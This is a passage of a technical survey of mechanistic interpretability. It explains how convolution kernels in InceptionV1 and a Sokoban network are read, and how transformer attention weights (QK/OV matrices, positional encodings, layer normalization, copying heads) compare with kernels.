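*High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. People had less reason to expect these neurons than curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in animals. High-low frequency detectors help detect the outline of a sharp object in front of a blurred background, because only one side of the outline has fine texture. They are also active where there is no outline, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

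Factorizing the kernels showed how the network builds high-low frequency detectors. Every detector uses the same two groups of inputs, one for fine texture and one for coarse, in a different arrangement. The inputs have no orientation, so the detector gets its orientation from where the kernels place them. Activations alone could not reveal this, because a different design could produce the same ones. In that design, earlier neurons would already detect a contrast between textures at a certain angle, and the detector would add up several of them along a line.

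To check this reading, the researchers made artificial textures, each of a single fineness, and rotated them to different angles. The fine-texture group responded to fine patterns and the coarse-texture group to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle, as expected from the kernels.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight are boundary detectors of some kind. For these eight, it mostly doesn't matter which side has the fine texture, since either arrangement suggests that one object has ended and another has begun. A neuron that detects a continuous shape can have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at positions where a boundary would mean the shape was interrupted.

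The same neurons occur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, 29% to 33% of the way through each network. When the researchers factorized the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they recovered the same fine and coarse groups with nearly opposite spatial patterns. This is stronger evidence of generality than most of the Circuits work offers, because the researchers compared how the networks build the feature. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four architectures, but called their evidence for recurring features and circuits anecdotal.

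### Dog heads facing left and right

The ImageNet competition requires a network to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects dog heads through four layers. In the first three, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Neurons in the fourth layer take positive input from both sets, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

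Here the kernels also show how the inputs are arranged in space, which a list of connected neurons would not. A neuron for a head with a neck has positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the center in different directions, so the snout falls at the same point in both cases. A cruder detector could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. InceptionV1 also has some more direct connections from parts of heads to the final detectors, so the two mirrored pathways are only part of the explanation.

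Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Reading a circuit should make it possible to predict such effects. The result supports the neuron's label and shows that later layers depend on the neuron. It doesn't test whether the two pathways need to inhibit each other, which would require removing only the negative weights between them.

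### Rotated and mirrored circuits

The curve, texture and dog-head circuits all contain copies of one weight pattern, rotated or mirrored. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, by analogy with the translation equivariance that convolution guarantees. If T is a rotation, and T(a) is the neuron that detects the rotated version of what neuron a detects, then:

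W[a → b] = W[T(a) → T(b)]

For rotation, the kernel on the right is also a rotated version of the kernel on the left. Convolution enforces the corresponding equality for shifts, but nothing in InceptionV1 enforces it for rotations or reflections. Training must have produced the equality in those cases, and it holds only approximately.

Sixteen kernels connect four early curve detectors at 90-degree intervals to four full ones. If each kernel depends only on the angle between its two detectors, there are four patterns to understand, and the other 12 kernels are rotated copies. Across the whole curve circuit, symmetries like this reduce the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

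Which patterns a reader sees depends on whether the neurons at each end have an orientation.

| Inputs | Outputs | Example | What the kernels look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orientation | Oriented | Fine and coarse texture to high-low frequency detectors | One arrangement, turned to each output's angle |
| Oriented | No orientation | Color contrasts at many angles to a detector of one color surrounded by another | One arrangement, turned to each input's angle |
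| Oriented | Oriented | Early curves to full curves | A pattern for each angle between input and output, which turns with the pair |

Neurons that detect rotated versions of the same feature are common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become more common in the middle layers. Some neurons differ only in the color they detect. A neuron that detects one color surrounded by its opposite tends to excite detectors of the same kind and color in the next layer and inhibit those for slightly different colors, and its weights to those for very different colors are near zero. The pattern that builds small circles from small curves recurs in later layers with larger curves and circles.

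Olah and colleagues chose some of these examples because they were clean, including the four curve detectors, which they picked for their even spacing and tidy weights. They warn that other color detectors have more complicated connections. Finding a family also requires going through many neurons, and a reader who treats each member as a copy of the others may miss an exception in one of them.

To check their interpretation, the researchers trained a different network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated versions and the other half had to ignore rotation. They predicted that if they had understood the families correctly, this network would learn similar ones. In mixed3b it did, with counterparts to the detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp protrusions and the direction of fur. The network classified images very badly, since the researchers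 had not tried to tune it, but the prediction could still have failed. The test concerned the new network's features, not the individual weights in InceptionV1.

*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) looks for symmetry without choosing neurons by eye. It averages the kernels in each layer of many trained networks, including VGG-16 and Inception-V3. Beyond the first layer, most of the averages are highly symmetric about their centers, although a few in ResNet-18 clearly are not. Families of kernels with a copy for every direction would produce such averages, but so could unrelated kernels whose asymmetries cancel.

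Gorton (2024) automated the search for families in mixed3b in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. For each photograph, Gorton recorded the activations at one point and at the matching point in rotated and mirrored versions, 32 versions in all. A second network then learned features that predicted the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original alone. The features grouped into families much like those the Circuits researchers had found by hand. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as expected from their shapes. This method could save a reader of weights a great deal of searching, but it uses only activations, so someone would still have to check that the kernels have the same symmetry.

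### Cars among the dog neurons

The car detector that illustrated superposition is in mixed4c, and its kernels are as clear as those of the curve detectors. Its outgoing weights are easier to misread because they lead to neurons that mainly detect dogs, and a reader who had labeled those neurons "dog" would conclude that a car is evidence of a dog.

The network had a clean car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others, as superposition predicts. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the network had failed to learn separate features. The kernels here are as easy to display as those in the curve circuit, but no single label fits the neurons they feed into.

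Such problems limited the researchers' progress. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Understanding a neuron here mostly means knowing what it responds to. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the Circuits work explained only a small part of the network at the level of weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

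If neurons are poor units for a description, researchers can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, usually a mixture of several neurons, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. Researchers developed this approach for language models, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to the five early layers that the Circuits researchers had studied most closely.

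The ten curve neurons leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton used the same kind of drawn curves as the original tests and found features that fill several of these gaps. No single neuron corresponds to any of these features, so someone who labeled every neuron correctly would still have missed them.

Gorton also split up neurons that had seemed to have several meanings. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the pressure to keep features inactive, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was an error of the autoencoder. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers had been unable to classify, contributed to features for changes in brightness, contrasts in color and certain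 edges. Gorton presents these as examples and does not systematically measure how many neurons can be split this way.

Each of InceptionV1's later layers consists of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes, and the features also spread across these branches. Gorton had at first assumed that a feature would stay within the branch whose kernel size suited it. But in an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, and many others were spread much more widely.

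None of this prevents a reader from using kernels. Olah and colleagues define the weight between two directions as well as between two neurons. Applied to a convolution, their definition gives a kernel between features:

F(a, b) = Σ r(o) · K(o, c, a, b) · d(c), summed over all c and o

Here d is the direction of the earlier feature and r is the direction used to measure the later one. The result is still a small grid indexed by relative position, so the weights between features show spatial structure, as they do between neurons. But the formula ignores the ReLU on each output neuron, and finding both directions requires a large set of activations. Gorton used about five billion for each autoencoder.

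In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to the middle layers, with autoencoders that keep only the 32 most active features at a time. One resulting circuit resembles the older dog-head circuit. Features in mixed4b for animals facing left and for animals facing right both feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which in turn feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov describes how to connect features through the weights, and also how to find connections without reading any kernel, by removing an activation and seeing what changes most in the next layer. Research on newer convolutional networks has also started from activations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt to classify aircraft, then trained an autoencoder on the network's last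 feature stage.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

All the circuits so far come from networks that classify photographs, so their readability might depend partly on the task. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that chooses moves in Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. It is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activations back into itself, and it runs through the three layers three times before each move.

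Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labeled 75. Twenty of them represent the future paths of boxes. If a "right" channel is active on a square, the network is set to push a box right when the box reaches that square. Other channels do the same for the player, combine several directions or mark the positions of objects.

With these labels, the kernels become easy to follow:

- Kernels from the image activate path channels next to boxes and targets. The network's first two layers have no non-linear step, so the researchers could multiply them into the next set of weights without the error that ReLUs cause in InceptionV1. The result is a 9×9 kernel from the image to each path channel, exact except near the edges.
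- Extension kernels lengthen a path by one square at a time. In a "right" channel, one kernel excites the square to the right and so continues a path forward from a box. Another excites the square to the left and continues a path backward from a target. Weaker kernels connect different directions and allow turns.
- Obstacles produce negative activations. The same extension kernels carry these back along a path and erase a route that has run into a wall.
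- Where two routes compete, kernels between channels for different directions make them inhibit each other on the same square, and the stronger one survives.

To test the labels, the researchers repeatedly cleared what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not mainly due to the number of channels. When the researchers edited the box-path channels to make the network choose a different move, it did so 86.3% of the time.

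The researchers also edited the kernels. In a level with two equally good routes, setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active, as the explanation predicted. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on certain winding levels larger than 15×15 its paths faded before they were complete. The researchers worked out from the weights which kernels to change and in which direction, and multiplying the kernels that maintain the paths by 1.2 extended the network's success to 25×25 levels. They had to substitute for the network's last layer, which fits only the original board size, and a larger multiplier of 1.4 could leave a path stuck in a loop.

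Unlike InceptionV1, this network has kernels that feed several sums called gates, which it multiplies together, so the effect of one kernel depends on the current values of others. The kernels were still readable, although the researchers needed activations to simplify the problem. They replaced each gate with its average value and found that the forget gate hardly mattered. Multiplying activations together therefore does not in itself make weights unreadable, which is relevant to attention because it also multiplies activations.

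The task was easier because the game has few kinds of object and only four directions, and many individual channels had clear meanings. Superposition was therefore probably a smaller problem than in a network that must recognize a thousand kinds of object. The board is also a grid on which the same rules apply everywhere, which suits convolution unusually well. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar extension kernels in four more networks that they trained independently, and most of these also had the inhibition between directions. But the kernels they display are averages of many kernels, and individual ones are often shifted or have an extra square or two. They could not label 21 channels, or explain when the network switches from one box to another or why moving the player one square sometimes changes the route it takes.

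## How attention sets connections from the input

Averaging the gates in the Sokoban network left its kernels readable. But for many attention heads, averaging the attention pattern over many texts would hide when one token affects another, which is what a reader most wants to know.

### One head, step by step

Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector of token i at the input to the head. Training fixes four weight matrices for each head: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The calculation has five steps.

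1. The head computes a query for each token, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ.
2. The score for token i attending to token j is the dot product of query and key, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query vector.
3. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). In a language model, the sum covers only token i and the tokens before it, because the later tokens are what the model has to predict.
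4. The head computes a value for each token, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, and takes a weighted sum, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
5. It multiplies the sum by W_O and adds the result, h(x)ᵢ = W_O rᵢ, to the residual stream of token i.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) shorten this by merging matrices that always occur together. Putting the first step into the second gives a score of xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, apart from the constant √d, so only the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K matters. In the same way, the last two steps use only W_OV = W_O W_V. If x stands for the vectors of all the tokens together, the whole head is:

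h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x)

The symbol ⊗ means the two operations act on different sides of x. A mixes information across positions, and W_OV transforms each token's vector the same way at every position. Token j therefore contributes Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to token i.

The products are also better to read than the four original matrices. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, points out that one can change W_Q and compensate in W_K without affecting any score, for example by doubling one and halving the other. Such changes alter the individual entries of W_Q and W_K, which therefore have no meaning of their own, but leave the entries of W_QK the same.

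W_QK and W_OV are weights, and A is an activation. A convolution has a different table of channel-to-channel weights for each offset, whereas attention, as *Translution* (2025) points out, uses the same matrices for all positions. A head connects every pair of positions through the same table, W_OV, multiplied by a single number from A that the network computes for that pair on that text. With those numbers held fixed, the head is a linear function of its input.

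### The same weights in three contexts

Suppose there are only two types of token, with vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Let W_Q be (1 0) and W_K be (0 2), so that each query and key is a single number. An a has a query of 1 and a key of 0, while a b has a query of 0 and a key of 2. The QK matrix is then:

```
             key a    key b
 query a       0        2
 query b       0        0
```

The attention score is 2 when the query is a and the key is b, and 0 for every other combination. The table gives the attention from the last token, which is an a in all three contexts.

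| Context | Scores | To first token | To second token | To itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, a | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| a, b, a | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| b, b, a | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

In the first row, for example, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the attention weight on the b is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.79.

The first token is always two positions before the last, but the strength of the connection between them is 0.79, 0.11 or 0.47 depending on the input, even though the weights are the same in every row. A convolution kernel would have the same weight at that offset each time. In the second row, the b is in a different position, and the attention has shifted to that position.

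In the third row, the tokens at both ends and the score between them are the same as in the first row, but the connection is weaker because a second b takes some of the attention. In a convolution, a second input would not change the weight on the first. With softmax, a reader who knows the weights and both tokens also needs to know the other tokens in the context to calculate the connection.

This matters more as texts get longer. If a single b occurs among 999 a's, a score of 2 gives it only 0.7% of the attention, and it would need a score of about 8.2 to receive 79% again. Scores are also meaningful only relative to other scores for the same query. If a query's scores are all 5, its attention is spread evenly, even though a score of 2 was enough to concentrate attention on b in the example. Elhage and colleagues note that, for this reason, weights in the QK matrix are not comparable between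 queries, and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

The competition between tokens for attention is sometimes predictable. The LessWrong post *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* approximates each token's share of attention as a position factor times a token factor, divided by the sum of these products over the whole context. For one group of heads, this sum depends mostly on the attending token's position and only a little on which tokens come before it, so a reader could treat it as roughly constant at a given position. This result applies to the first layer, where the head's input is still close to the tokens themselves.

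Connections that depend on the input make a network harder to read, but they are a large part of why transformers work so well on text. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) cites research on language models built from gated convolutions, whose filters are the same for every text. In that research, associative recall, which means finding an earlier match for the current token and retrieving what went with it, accounted for 82% of the gap in prediction quality between those models and attention-based models. The match can be at any distance, so looking at a fixed offset won't reliably find it.

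### Convolution as a special case of attention

Some heads do attend to a fixed offset. Over four tokens, a head that always attends to the previous token has the following attention pattern, with one row for each attending token:

```
        1   2   3   4
  1     1   0   0   0
  2     1   0   0   0
  3     0   1   0   0
  4     0   0   1   0
```

The first token has no predecessor, and softmax has to put its attention somewhere, so it attends to itself. Every other token receives W_OV times the vector of the token before it, exactly as it would from a convolution with a single kernel position. Adding one such head for each position in the kernel gives the whole convolution, which Elhage and colleagues write as:

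W ∗ x = Σ_v Aᵛ ⊗ W_v

Here v runs over the kernel's offsets, Aᵛ is the pattern that always attends to offset v, and W_v is the table of channel-to-channel weights at that offset. A 5×5 convolution becomes 25 heads, one for each offset. Attention therefore generalizes convolution, with heads in place of relative positions.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that attention can produce these patterns on an image. Their construction sets the content part of the query and key weights to zero, so the score depends only on the offset δ between two pixels:

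s = −α‖δ − Δ‖², up to a constant

The score is highest at the chosen offset Δ. With α = 5, a pixel far from the image's edge puts about 97% of its attention there, and a larger α can bring the share arbitrarily close to 100%. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) uses this construction to convert trained convolutional layers into attention layers.

The general construction needs K² heads for a K×K kernel, each at least as wide as the convolution's output. The small language models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically have 12 heads per layer, each 64 dimensions wide. An arbitrary 5×5 convolution would need 25 heads, more than one layer has, and the heads would often be too narrow. Simple kernels need fewer heads. The kernel described earlier that detects where fine texture stops has weights of 1, 2 and 1 on the left and −1, −2 and −1 on the right. One head could spread its attention over the three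 left-hand positions in shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with an OV weight of 4, and another could do the same on the right with an OV weight of −4. A single head could not do both, because attention is never negative and the head has only one OV matrix.

Cordonnier and colleagues also trained networks with six attention layers to classify small images. They gave each layer nine heads, to match a 3×3 kernel, and started the heads at random offsets. After training, the heads in the first layers attended to positions that formed a grid around each pixel, while those in deeper layers attended farther away. When the network instead learned its own encoding of relative position, some heads in the early layers still learned to attend to single pixels. In both experiments, the attention scores depended only on position, so no head could select by content. The results show that attention restricted to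 positions tends to learn something like convolution in early layers, but not whether it would do the same if the scores could also depend on content. Cordonnier and colleagues did not test text.

Elhage and colleagues hoped that this link would help people read transformers. For an MLP neuron in a one-layer transformer, they multiply out the weights to get one set of input weights for the token at the neuron's own position and another for each head. A head's set gives the effect each token would have on the neuron if the head attended to it. These weights resemble a kernel whose entries correspond to heads instead of offsets. But heads lack the natural spatial arrangement of kernel entries, so a reader has to find out what each head attends to before interpreting its weights.

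### Heads that select by position and by content

A previous-token head has nearly the same attention pattern on every text, so a reader can treat the pattern as a constant and read the OV matrix much like a kernel entry. Other heads have patterns that no fixed offset describes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to the previous verb. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes HeadVis, a tool for viewing attention patterns, which researchers used to find heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and the first items of two lists.

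Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) defined the distinction precisely in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally on a text if shuffling the tokens before the attending token leaves the score at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically if each token keeps its score when it moves, as b did in the worked example. They proved that a head can do both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. They measured heads in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models by swapping blocks of text in a prompt that listed 256 people and their favorite colors, and checking whether the attention stayed at the same positions or moved with the text.

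In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) summarize the earlier measurements as showing that positional heads tend to occur in early layers and symbolic heads in deeper ones. Their experiments show that a positional head can still differ from a convolution kernel. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer on two puzzles. In one, the model must go back the number of tokens given by a number in the input, and the token there may contain another number to follow. In the other, it must use a letter to find the right earlier pair of letters. The number puzzle required both kinds of head, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones.

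A head that solves the number puzzle counts as positional because it ignores what the earlier tokens are. But a 2 attends two tokens back and a 4 attends four tokens back, so the offset still depends on the input. A head behaves like a kernel entry only if its attention depends on neither what the attending token is nor what the earlier tokens are.

Many heads also combine position with content. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text, where its attention presumably does little. The head has a fixed offset, as a kernel does, but the connection is strong only when the token there is an apostrophe. A reader would need both the offset and the token to describe the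 head, and could get neither from the OV matrix.

### How position enters the score

The QK matrix in the worked example does not encode position. The last token receives the same total from b, a, a as from a, b, a, because the head adds up the same three vectors with the same weights. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without any encoding of position cannot learn the previous-token pattern. If a token occurs twice, both copies have the same key and get the same score, even when only one of them is the previous token. Transformers add position information in several ways, and the choice affects what someone can read from the weights.

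García-Castellanos and colleagues distinguish three families of position encoding.

| Encoding | Score, leaving out the constant √d | Effect on reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | (xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + pⱼ) | One QK matrix handles content and position together |
| Additive relative | xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + b(j − i) | The preference for each offset is a separate number |
| Rotary | xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K xⱼ | There is a different effective QK matrix for each offset |

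In the absolute version, each position has its own vector p, which the model adds to the token's vector. Multiplying out the score gives four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A reader can find a head's preferred offsets by multiplying W_QK by the position vectors. The additive version is even easier to read, because b is a list of numbers indexed by relative position, like a kernel.

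Rotary encoding, which Llama 3 and Gemma use, is harder. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token. The slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian in the standard version. Since a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors, rotating both by the same amount changes nothing, and only the difference in position affects the score. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) gives the effective QK matrix for an offset δ as:

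B(δ) = W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K

The ordinary product W_Qᵀ W_K is B(0). It is exact only for a token attending to itself.

To see what the product leaves out, take a query with one pair of numbers (q₁, q₂) and a key (k₁, k₂). If the offset between the tokens corresponds to an angle θ, the score is:

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos θ + (q₂k₁ − q₁k₂) sin θ

The ordinary product contains only the first bracket. For example, if a pair turns by one radian per token and has key (1, 0) and query (0.54, −0.84), the first bracket is 0.54 and the second is −0.84, so the score is highest one token back. The query (0.54, 0.84) has the same first bracket but matches best one token ahead, so the product alone is not enough to distinguish the two queries. The next table shows how the score varies with distance for a fast pair and a slow pair when the query matches best one token back.

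| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair, 1 radian per token | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.96 |
| Slow pair, 0.0001 radians per token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast pair favors the previous token, but it gives almost the same score seven tokens back because it has nearly completed a full turn. A head can avoid such repeats by combining pairs with different speeds. The slow pair's score hardly depends on distance, which makes it suitable for matching content. Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 7B, where previous-token heads mostly used the fastest pairs and the model as a whole strongly favored the slowest. They measured queries and keys on passages of Shakespeare, so the evidence comes from activations. The slow pairs still depend somewhat on distance. Over a context of 128,000 tokens, even the slowest standard pair turns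 about twice, and Llama 3 uses slower rotations.

The missing term matters in practice. When Li removed it from one previous-token head in each of three rotary models, the models stopped performing induction, which is continuing a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Li also compared the QK matrices of previous-token heads in seven models. In the three rotary models, these matrices acted more like rotations than those of most other heads. In the four models that encode position differently, they acted less like rotations than most. Heads that behave the same way can therefore show different patterns in their weights, and a pattern learned from GPT-2 may not be a reliable guide to Llama. The sample is small, however, and only one of the seven models uses an additive encoding.

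The scores are still readable with rotary encoding. A head with 64-dimensional queries has 32 pairs, and B(δ) can be calculated at every offset from two fixed matrices per pair, one for the cosine and one for the sine. B(δ) depends only on relative position, as a convolution kernel does. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the unrotated part matches content regardless of position, so the ordinary QK product is correct for that part. The extra calculation is considerable, but it uses only fixed weights. The connections vary from one text to another because of softmax and the tokens themselves.

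In all three families, the OV matrix is the same at every offset. García-Castellanos and colleagues propose rotating the values as well, which makes the effective OV matrix W_O R(δ) W_V. They call the result an attentive convolution because, like a convolution, it has a different table of weights for each offset, and it scales each table by a number computed from the input. They report that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation. Each head in such a model has a family of OV matrices to examine as well as a family of QK matrices.

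### Layer normalization

There is one more quantity that the weights do not determine. Before a head reads from the residual stream, most transformers apply layer normalization:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the average of the numbers in the vector x, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are weights. Subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so a reader can merge it, along with γ and β, into the neighboring weights. Dividing by σ can't be merged this way because σ depends on the vector. Many convolutional networks instead use batch normalization, which divides by a constant after training and so can be merged entirely.

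With the other parts merged and constant terms left out, the score becomes xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ). In the worked example, doubling σ for the last token would reduce the score for b from 2 to 1, and b's share of attention in the context b, a, a would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. The head reads xⱼ / σⱼ, so σⱼ also scales what the head moves. Each σ depends on everything earlier layers have added to that token's vector, so a component can weaken other components' signals by writing in an unrelated direction. Because σ is always positive, it can change the strength of a connection but not its sign.

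In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on this scaling. In each of the four sizes of GPT-2, they replaced σ with a constant in one place at a time, briefly retraining the model after each replacement. On text similar to GPT-2's training data, the finished models' prediction loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's.

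They also measured how much the scaling distorts a common estimate, made with σ held fixed, of each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token. The error averaged about half the size of the true effect in the smallest original GPT-2 and was zero in the version without normalization. Input-dependent scaling therefore makes readings much less accurate, even though GPT-2 can do nearly as well without it. The retrained models are similar to the originals inside but not identical, and the largest failed badly on a few unusual texts, so anyone who reads a circuit in one of them would need to check it in the original.

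## Reading the QK and OV matrices

To read a kernel in InceptionV1, a person labels the channels at both ends and then looks at the weights between them. The QK and OV matrices connect coordinates of the residual stream, which need not mean anything individually, so there is nothing to label. But the stream starts as tokens and ends as scores for the next token. In a small enough model, a reader can multiply each matrix by the embedding or unembedding matrices so that its rows and columns both correspond to tokens.

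### One attention layer

Elhage and colleagues (2021) did this for language models with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Let W_E be the matrix that converts a token into a vector and W_U the matrix that converts the final vector into scores for the next token. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, the scores after token i are:

scores = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ, summed over all heads and all tokens j up to i

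The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the heads. It can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a term for every token it attends to. With one layer, the head's attention scores are also computed directly from the tokens, through W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E.

Each head therefore has two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The expanded QK matrix gives the score for one token attending to another. The expanded OV matrix shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. Leaving aside position and normalization, these tables and the softmax fully describe the head, and calculating the tables doesn't require running the model.

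Reading the tables together gives triples that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: an earlier source token, the current (destination) token, and a next token. In one of their examples, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes", as in "Knesset". Other heads correct for how the model splits words. " Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the name becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

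The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Suppose also that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the score of "mind" and 3 to the score of "bay".

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

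The head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, which is useful, but it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. It can't avoid this, because its effect is a product:

effect = f₁(source, destination) × f₂(source, next token)

Neither the QK nor the OV matrix depends on both the destination token and the next token, so this head cannot correct the error, though the direct path or another head could offset it. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models. The factored weights make it obvious why the model favored "keep in bay", which would be hard to explain from its output alone.

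The expanded QK and OV matrices are hard to read because they are so large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has about 2.5 billion entries, and a layer of 12 heads has 24 such matrices. A neuron in mixed3a, by comparison, has 4,800 weights. Each expanded matrix contains less information than its size suggests, because it is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, which together have 6.4 million entries. This factorization reduces the computation needed, but it doesn't make the matrices shorter to read, because the 64 intermediate coordinates have no labels.

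Elhage and colleagues mostly looked for the largest entries, as people do when reading convolution kernels, which leaves a long tail of smaller entries unexamined. An entry near zero can also mislead, because a head's entry for a pair of tokens may be small only because another head already handles that pair. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of these models to having the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully known but too large for anyone to keep in mind.

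### Copying heads

Many of the largest entries have to do with copying. Attending to a token raises the score of that same token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones, while the QK matrix limits this to places where the token might plausibly come next. To detect copying without searching billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales:

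Mv = λv

In the equation Mv = λv, the factor λ is the eigenvalue. If M is an expanded OV matrix, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the scores of the same combination. The combination might represent plural words or different spellings of one word. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of copying, which agreed with the researchers' reading of the largest entries.

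Positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying, however. Consider this OV matrix for two tokens, a and b:

```
                 attend to a    attend to b
 score of a          −1             −2
 score of b           3              4
```

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to a lowers the score of a. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own scores on average but not in every case. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonals and at how often a token raised its own score more than any other. These measures gave similar results, but the researchers did not consider any of them a fully satisfactory definition of copying. Some heads in slightly larger models copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words without copying the words, and it is unclear whether a definition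 should include them.

### Virtual weights between components

Multiplying the matrices of any two components through the residual stream gives virtual weights, such as the expanded OV matrix. In the table, W_in and W_out are the input and output weights of an MLP layer.

| Direct path | Virtual weights | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| Current token to next-token scores | W_U W_E | Which tokens tend to follow which |
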